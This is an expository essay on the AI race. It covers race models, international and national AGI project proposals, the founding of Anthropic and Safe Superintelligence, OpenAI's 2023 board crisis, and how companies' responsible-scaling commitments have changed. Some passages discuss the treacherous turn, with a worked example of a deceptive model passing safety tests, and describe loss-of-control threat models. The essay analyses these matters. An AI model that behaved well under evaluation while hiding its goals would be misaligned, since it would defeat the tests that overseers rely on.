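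A newcomer could still help in ways that the model leaves out. It might invent a precaution that takes little effort for its rivals to copy, or produce evidence of danger that persuades a government to restrain everyone. If it hires so many of a careless team's researchers that the team drops out, *n* doesn't rise. It might also be so much more capable than the others that it can be careful without losing its lead, as Hassabis hoped DeepMind would be. The case for Anthropic rests largely on effects of this kind.

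A team that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a reason to hurry. Suppose a team has no enmity towards its rival, but thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and the rival's with probability 0.5. It thinks a safe outcome is 40 percentage points more likely if it wins, so it will give up some safety to win. If every team thinks its rivals are careless, they all speed up, though at most one of them can be the safest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar problem, the "Saviour's Trap", which arises when developers invest different amounts in safety.

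### Several builders under one rule

A common speed limit might achieve much of what a merger would. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on stronger models. Arriving early improves a company's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. Gan's main example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three companies race at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project:

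| Arrangement | Computing power spent on stronger models | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95%, the most possible | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

If only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace, the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of the reduction when the rule binds all three. The figures are illustrative because Gan chose many of the inputs, but the difference between one company's restraint and a rule for all of them is large.

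Gan also finds that companies would slow to the same pace as under the rule if they all published every advance immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Goertzel could cite this in favour of open development. But the catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the result doesn't address deliberate misuse. Companies would also regain some of the incentive to race if they published late, kept some research private or faced foreign rivals.

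### Safety that does not slow a team down

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from capability, so in their model every precaution reduces speed. In practice, precautions often do slow developers down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. An AI that ignores instructions, for example, is a bad product. If we change the model so that the first 0.4 of safety doesn't slow teams down, five teams with μ and *e* at 1 choose *s* = 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%.

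How much this helps depends on which failures show up before the race is over. Customers will reject an assistant that deletes their files, but they can't reject one for a fault that appears only once it is powerful, the danger Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Companies may also respond to safety improvements by moving faster. In Gan's model, they did so when safety research became more productive, and lost roughly 26% to 34% of the benefit.

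### One project, for a country or for many

Many countries jointly fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A "CERN for AI" usually means a project in which countries build advanced AI together, but people also use the phrase for other things. Koukoulopoulos (2026), for example, uses it in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* in a call for scientists to organise a response to AI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has one of the more concrete proposals, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI.

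The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four could block one. All the founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model, though half the computing power would still be on American soil. The physical checks matter because once the AGI worked, the United States would need its partners least and be most tempted to ignore the treaty.

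A national crash programme would concentrate the work further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes US energy secretary Chris Wright calling the race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. President Trump has since put director of national intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* likens to the Manhattan Project. But the original project put the work under military command, while American companies are still building AI separately.

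Merging companies might not improve safety, even under the model's assumptions. In the model, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5. Suppose they merge into two national projects, one American and one Chinese, and each government regards the other's victory as a disaster. Enmity rises to 1, which offsets the effect of having three fewer competitors, and *s* stays at 0.5.

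Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, expect worse than that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence roughly as follows:

1. Rivals would notice a project that large, because satellites can see the data centres.
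2. If the United States lost control of its AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else.
3. If the United States kept control, it could dictate terms to China.
4. China therefore has reason to disable the project before it succeeds, whichever outcome it expects.

They think the same reasoning already restrains every great power, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for dominance should expect sabotage, starting with covert interference and escalating to open attacks on data centres if that fails. They would also add controls to keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and would have each country strengthen its economy and military with AI.

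Hendrycks and colleagues argue more convincingly against a crash programme than for relying on sabotage. A state can recognise a missile launch, but it may struggle to tell a bid for superintelligence from the training of an ordinary commercial model. It might attack a harmless project and start a war, or miss a dangerous one whose AI improves itself quickly on existing computers. To reduce these risks, they recommend inspections and agreed stages of escalation, but these would require some of the cooperation they consider too unreliable for a voluntary moratorium.

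China would have similar reasons to attack a joint project that excluded it. Forethought's plan invites China to join, though not as a founder, and gives a share of the profits to countries that stop training frontier models. The plan therefore depends on China accepting an American veto in exchange, at least until definitive arrangements replace the interim treaty, which is due to happen within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Trager (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope at present that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI, and proposes an international body to set standards instead.

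### Who controls the only project

A single team in Armstrong's model has nobody to race, so it takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. But this result counts a safe win by anyone as a success. When enmity (*e*) is 1, everyone outside the winning team considers that win as bad as a disaster. They may be right, since enmity can reflect a realistic fear of what the winner would do to them.

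Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. Merging companies makes this danger worse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and its insiders could more easily make them secretly loyal to one person. It would also be closely tied to the US government, leaving fewer independent institutions to resist a coup.

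According to the same research note, merging projects would probably not reduce racing very much, because teams inside one project can compete, regulation could restrain separate companies, and China might respond by speeding up. It tentatively concludes that centralising western development would probably be bad overall. The later plan modelled on Intelsat is more favourable to a single project, largely because no one country would fully control it.

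Scott Alexander is much less worried about who ends up in control. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that a singularity would produce such abundance that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg would have little reason to oppress anyone, and that the choice between them matters far less than whether humanity survives. He admits that this relies heavily on the ruler not being a sadist. His argument also assumes that rulers oppress people mainly out of fear or scarcity, but some have done it out of conviction, and nobody could remove one who controlled the only superintelligence.

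### Whether there is a race to win

Alexander mainly argues that people talk about an AI race without asking what winning it would mean. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. The same happened with cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had the bomb or didn't, whereas a company two years behind in AI has a somewhat worse AI.

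Alexander allows two exceptions. If somebody works out how to align AI and others won't use the method, it would be good for the careful group to win the race. The other exception is an intelligence explosion so fast that a rival six months ahead gains centuries' worth of technology overnight. Alexander doubts that this will happen while computing power limits progress. If it did, he thinks nobody would have time to correct the AI between one version and the next, so the winner would probably lose control of it. He complains that many people who want to win the race dismiss alignment because they see AI as an ordinary technology, then reject delay because they think AI is too important to lose.

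Many outcomes are possible between AI spreading gradually, as electricity did, and an overnight intelligence explosion. If AI makes its own development two or three times as fast, a six-month lead could bring a serious military advantage without making the leader unbeatable, and governments have raced for smaller advantages than that.

In Armstrong's model, a technology like electricity has low enmity, because the losers soon get it too. With μ = 1, five teams take every precaution once enmity (*e*) is 0.2 or lower. But enmity depends on what the teams expect to lose. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AGI will transform society is itself a source of pressure to be first, an idea they trace to Vinge's 1993 paper. Two governments that believe the first AGI will decide everything may therefore cut their precautions to get it, even if Alexander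 is right and the loser would have caught up within a year.

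## Two departures from OpenAI create Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, 2019 to 2024

When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, the remaining founders still needed billions of dollars for computers. They decided to accept investors while keeping a nonprofit in charge. Seven employees left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Both companies set out to build the same technology more safely.

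The safety-minded builder argument makes such departures likely. If people join a company because of it and later decide that their employer is careless, they have the same reason to start another company. They have less reason to leave if they can correct their employer from inside, so it matters who could overrule whom at OpenAI.

### A ceiling on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff, about 100 people, into a partnership called OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) argued that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise billions while serving its mission. It called the new arrangement a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed limit and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment.

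Someone who invested $10 million could therefore get back at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $5 billion, the nonprofit would take the other $4 billion, but if it grew to only $500 million, the cap would have no effect. Until their money had grown a hundredfold, investors gained from each extra dollar of profit just as they would in any other company, and had the same reason to push for products. The cap determined who would own the wealth if OpenAI built AGI, but did little to slow the company down before then.

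The nonprofit's board was supposed to do that. It controlled the partnership, whose first duty was to OpenAI's Charter. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that this duty came before their own financial stake, a warning printed in a big purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Karnofsky, who had advised donors in 2012 not to fund the Singularity Institute.

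OpenAI also said that it would develop new technology instead of commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Microsoft pledged $1 billion at around the same time and provided cloud computing. OpenAI argued that selling its own product would distract it, so it would license some of its technology and let Microsoft do most of the selling. But it launched its own commercial product a year later.

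The licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. This was potentially the strongest protection, because it limited what the largest investor could own. But according to TechRepublic, OpenAI and Microsoft may have agreed to define AGI in their contract as a product that generates $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a dangerous system that earned little would not count as AGI. Microsoft's economic interest in the partnership eventually reached 49%, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*.

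### Seven people leave

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Anthropic's founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they quit OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year.

Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic's founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI about *how* to develop and sell AI systems. He denied the common claims that they left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked selling AI, and he had himself helped to commercialise the language model GPT-3. He said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could take people you trust and pursue your own. In an earlier interview with *Fortune*,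 he said the group believed both that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling them up was not enough without work on safety.

The group had unusually good reasons for the first belief, because some of its members had done the most to show how to build powerful AI, even though they were among the people most worried about it. Several had worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and the team had led the training of GPT-3. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they also did this work because they thought AIs able to read and write would be easier to engage with human values.

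Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. He had discussed the risk from AGI with Dario Amodei by phone in 2011.

Leaving let the founders decide for themselves how cautious to be. But OpenAI lost seven people who might have argued for caution, and the race had another competitor.

### The case for a safety company at the frontier

Anthropic's reasons for building AI, most of which it set out in *Core views*, amount to this argument:

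1. AI may equal or surpass people at most intellectual tasks, possibly within a decade.
2. Nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably.
3. The research that could fix this needs frontier models.
4. A company at the frontier can influence the norms that other companies follow and the policies that governments adopt.
5. So people who care about safety should run a company that builds frontier models.

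**Premise 1** needs evidence that more computing power will keep producing general ability, not just better scores on familiar tests. Anthropic pointed out that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and guessed that the best models of 2023 had used another 50 times as much. It expected roughly another thousandfold increase within five years, and so put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%, a figure that now looks very cautious. By November 2026 Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued.

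Anthropic explained **premise 2** with a chess analogy. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's, and people may soon be in the novice's position with AI. Many researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind would have agreed, so the premise supports doing safety research but doesn't explain why that research needed another company.

**Premise 3** matters more to the argument. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. To test the premise, researchers would have to check whether results from small models carry over to large ones. *Core views* itself contains some evidence against the premise, since Anthropic's early successes at reverse-engineering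 language models came from small ones, and it planned to study deception by training deceptive behaviour into models too weak to be dangerous.

Even if the research needs frontier models, safety researchers could work inside an existing company or get access from outside instead of owning the models themselves. Anthropic replied in a footnote that ordinary customer access is not enough, because researchers need to inspect and retrain the model. That is fair, but a company or a government could arrange deeper access, as Anthropic later did for METR. The premise therefore also assumes that no existing owner would give safety researchers enough access and influence, as the founders had presumably concluded about OpenAI.

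*Core views* barely mentions **premise 4**. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* states it more clearly, saying that the company's ability to foster a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, depends on being technically and commercially viable. Evidence for the premise would have to show that rivals took precautions they would otherwise have skipped. A rival that copies Anthropic's safety framework might have written one anyway, under pressure from governments. Rivals are also most likely to copy precautions that improve their products, and they need the least encouragement to adopt those. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on *Core views*, Matuschak asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work at all.

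### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

The strongest objection to founding another AI company is that a well-funded newcomer makes its competitors hurry. Anthropic acknowledged this danger and wrote that it must avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Anthropic replied that it could build frontier models without advertising how. It generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a commercial race. Anthropic deployed Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The delay was a sacrifice, since Anthropic might otherwise have had the first famous chatbot.

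The reply suits a company that stays slightly behind the frontier, but Anthropic no longer does. In November 2026 Zvi reported that OpenAI's newest model was three points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on one well-known index and level with it on another. *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, then released models such as Claude 3 Opus that did, without clearly admitting to a change of policy. *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind, so whether Anthropic misled anyone depends mostly on what it said in private.

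Anthropic can still argue that its rivals would have released similar models at about the same time anyway. This is plausible for any single release but less convincing for the whole industry, because each of three companies can truthfully say that the other two would have carried on without it, and all three then race.

Matuschak's main complaint was that *Core views* never discusses incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. The pressure matters most in what Anthropic calls the pessimistic scenario, in which making powerful AI safe is essentially impossible and the company's job would be to warn others and help stop development. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though it might be in this scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

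Bostrom's treacherous turn makes such evidence hard to get. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is deceptive, and uses a test that good models pass 95% of the time and deceptive ones 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

The developer has learned almost nothing. A test that deceptive models passed only 10% of the time would lower the figure to under 3%. Anthropic hoped to get such a test from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a neural network back into an algorithm that people can understand, but it called this "a big, risky bet". Without such a test, executives with a model to sell could sincerely be reassured by results that a more worried person would consider worthless, so it matters who can overrule those executives.

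### A trust that chooses directors

Stockholders normally elect a company's directors, and only stockholders can remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit, but that legal form gives the public no way to make them do so.

In September 2023 Anthropic described its remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic said the trust would choose a majority within four years. It expected the trust to stay out of everyday business but make sure that directors took catastrophic risks seriously,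 even if that meant letting a rival release a model first.

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. One of the first was Paul Christiano, who had worked on the mathematics of Friendly AI with Yudkowsky in 2012, and two others ran organisations linked to effective altruism. Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, became a trustee later. When Anthropic introduced him, it described his government experience.

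Anthropic deliberately let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, because it considered the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix mistakes. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The second objection is important because a trust that acts only when stockholders agree adds no check on them.

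The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering in 2026 filled in some of the gaps. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
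| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, so four of them can control the whole block. If these votes count towards the supermajority that can change the trust, outside investors can't abolish the trust without the founders, and the founders can't abolish it alone. That would protect the trust from outside investors but leave it heavily dependent on the people it is supposed to supervise.

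The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do it. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from the Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The exemption therefore gives one of Anthropic's founders more influence.

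### Five days in November 2023

Two months after Anthropic described its trust, OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to use its own power. By then the board had shrunk to six: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for the company, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The outsiders needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever gave them his. On 17 November the four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

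The directors explained little more than that, even to the staff. Within three days, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The directors gave in after Anthropic turned down their proposal for a merger. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

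The 2019 structure gave investors no vote, so they had no legal power to reinstate Altman, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* says that they did reinstate him. But investors and employees could leave the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no staff. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the technology.

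The capped-profit structure had helped create this problem. OpenAI had introduced employee equity to attract staff, and in November 2023 it was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk. Many employees probably also trusted Altman more than directors who would not explain themselves. Employees had all signed papers saying the mission came first, but they were still free to resign.

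Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the Charter, since OpenAI's duty was to humanity. But firing OpenAI's leader would not have stopped the work, because the staff could have continued it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

It is less clear that the directors were trying to make OpenAI more cautious. Globes describes an ideological clash between Sutskever, who wanted to limit the models, and Altman, who wanted profits. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board stood to benefit from that finding, but Toner's later account also centred on honesty. She said, for example, that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.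 The two explanations overlap, because directors need reliable information from the chief executive to judge whether the company is being safe.

Anthropic's trust has the same vulnerability. The trustees could replace a majority of the directors, and the new directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, but the other founders and the staff could then leave for a rival eager to hire them. The trustees would be more likely to succeed if employees understood their reasons beforehand.

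In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit's control. Altman had wanted to separate the two, and Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the plan took him only partway there. But the plan did remove the cap on profits. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Former OpenAI employees had founded one of the most successful of those companies, so their departure helped weaken the case for giving the nonprofit most of the wealth.

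### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

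The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had "by that date". If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, it would have 800 units three years later. The team's 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2.5%.

OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that ChatGPT's success led OpenAI to focus on products and revenue, leaving Sutskever's team with fewer resources. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders couldn't check at the time whether it was keeping its promise.

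Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that their team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that week, ten months after forming it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Having a company with a reputation for safety to join makes it easier for researchers to resign on principle, because they can keep working with frontier models. The most worried people also gradually collect in one place, and the companies they leave hear less from them.

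### One product and no releases on the way

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor who had once led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher. SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" superintelligence lab. Its only goal and product is a safe superintelligence, and it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It says that having no other products insulates its work from short-term commercial pressure.

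This removes one cause of the trouble at OpenAI, because a company with no customers doesn't have to choose between running its chatbot and giving computers to its safety team. But the plan resembles the Singularity Institute's old hope of a small team working in secret, and Wei Dai's objection applies to it too, that such a team can't be confident it has found every hidden flaw. SSI had about 20 employees in early 2025, according to JNS, and job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals. Its website mentions no outside body that could overrule its managers.

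The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a related objection to Sutskever in November 2025. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and fixed the failures they noticed, and Patel saw no reason for superintelligence to be different. Sutskever answered that SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually. Gradual release helps only if the first release is weak enough for people to survive its failures.

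Sutskever said "Maybe" when asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. He still liked being out of the "rat race", but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and the world might benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. He had come to think that people, including most AI researchers, cannot imagine very powerful AI until someone shows it to them, and that governments and companies will take safety more seriously once they have seen it. Other companies give a similar reason for releasing their models step by step.

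Sutskever also thought capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He suggested building AI that cares about all sentient life, partly because a sentient AI might find this easier than caring about humans alone. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings might then be AIs, which makes this a strange goal for anyone who wants people to stay in control. Sutskever agreed that this might not be the best criterion.

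Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised large sums without a product to sell. Its *Updates* (2025) records $1 billion raised in September 2024. CTech reported that by July 2025 the total had passed $3 billion and investors valued the company at $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI and failed, then hired Gross, who had left SSI on 29 June. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president.

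Patel noted that OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. He argued that testing a new idea takes little computing power, noting that no experiment used to develop the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran on more than 64 processors. He accepted that building the best system takes far more computing power.

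SSI has since started to scale up. In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply chips that would increase its computing power about tenfold. CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* gives the size of the investment. The announcement still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". Weeks later, Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It also reported that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected SSI's first language model within days. No launch seems to have followed. SSI's freedom from commercial pressure depends on how long its investors, who now have several billion dollars more at stake, are willing to wait.

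## How the companies' safety commitments have fared, 2023 to 2026

People who found an AI company for the sake of safety are betting that they will slow down when the technology becomes dangerous, even if they lose money or fall behind competitors. For years outsiders could hardly check whether they would, because no company had written down what it would count as dangerous. In 2023 the frontier companies began publishing safety frameworks, which are rules on the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before the company trains it further or releases it. Since then anyone has been able to compare the companies' conduct with their promises.

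### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's framework, the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered Claude 2 and similar models, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that passed half of a set of tasks that tested whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help.

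For misuse, the rules worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic names a capability threshold, such as giving terrorists substantial help with a biological weapon.
2. While training a model, it regularly tests for signs that the model is getting close to the threshold.
3. If a test gives a warning, Level 3 safeguards apply. To continue training, Anthropic needs security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model. To release it, Anthropic also needs experts to spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from it, and fail.
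4. If the security isn't ready, Anthropic stops training until it is.

Anthropic's tests had a safety margin. The company would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, and aimed to design them to give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model became dangerous at 600 units, the warnings would start at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test, at 396, would catch it well before 600. But nobody knew the actual dangerous level, because no model had reached it. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024, when it decided that the science of testing was too immature to support one.

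Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not for ordinary competition. When Anthropic judged how much danger its own models added, it left other companies' models out of the baseline because, it reasoned, a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable.

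### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes, and these are the main ones that narrowed or dropped a promise:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Early signs of self-copying lead to more tests, and no longer trigger Level 3 safeguards automatically |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next level before it builds models at the current one |
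| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause when its safeguards aren't ready |
| July 2026 | AI that merely keeps progress from slowing down does not count as having automated AI research |

Several of these changes have sensible reasons. For example, Anthropic came to think that the modest self-copying ability it had picked in 2023 wasn't dangerous enough to need Level 3. It also tightened the policy in places, for instance by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews. But the change on insiders came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to need Level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out on the day of the release that Anthropic had not worked out detailed tests for Level 4, which it had once promised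 to do before reaching Level 3. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the promise to pause, a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since October 2024, however, Anthropic had said in a footnote that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic dropped the promise altogether on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

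One reason was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Another reason was that governments had done little, although Anthropic had counted on them to act as the dangers became clear. The last was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

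Anthropic rejected the option of defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan gave *Time* a similar explanation, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

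Anthropic's founders thought they had to be at the frontier to do any good, so a promise to leave it whenever safety required was always going to be hard to keep. The theory of races also only partly supports the new argument. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still lowers the risk, though by much less than a common rule does.

What remains is a set of promises that depend on competitors:

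| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every rival at that level can make such an argument | To be at least as careful as they are, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
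| A rival is close behind and careless | Nothing specific |

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when it is in a close race with a careless rival, and that case most worried the people who wanted a binding promise.

Much also depends on what counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the speed has doubled. Anthropic may measure progress differently.

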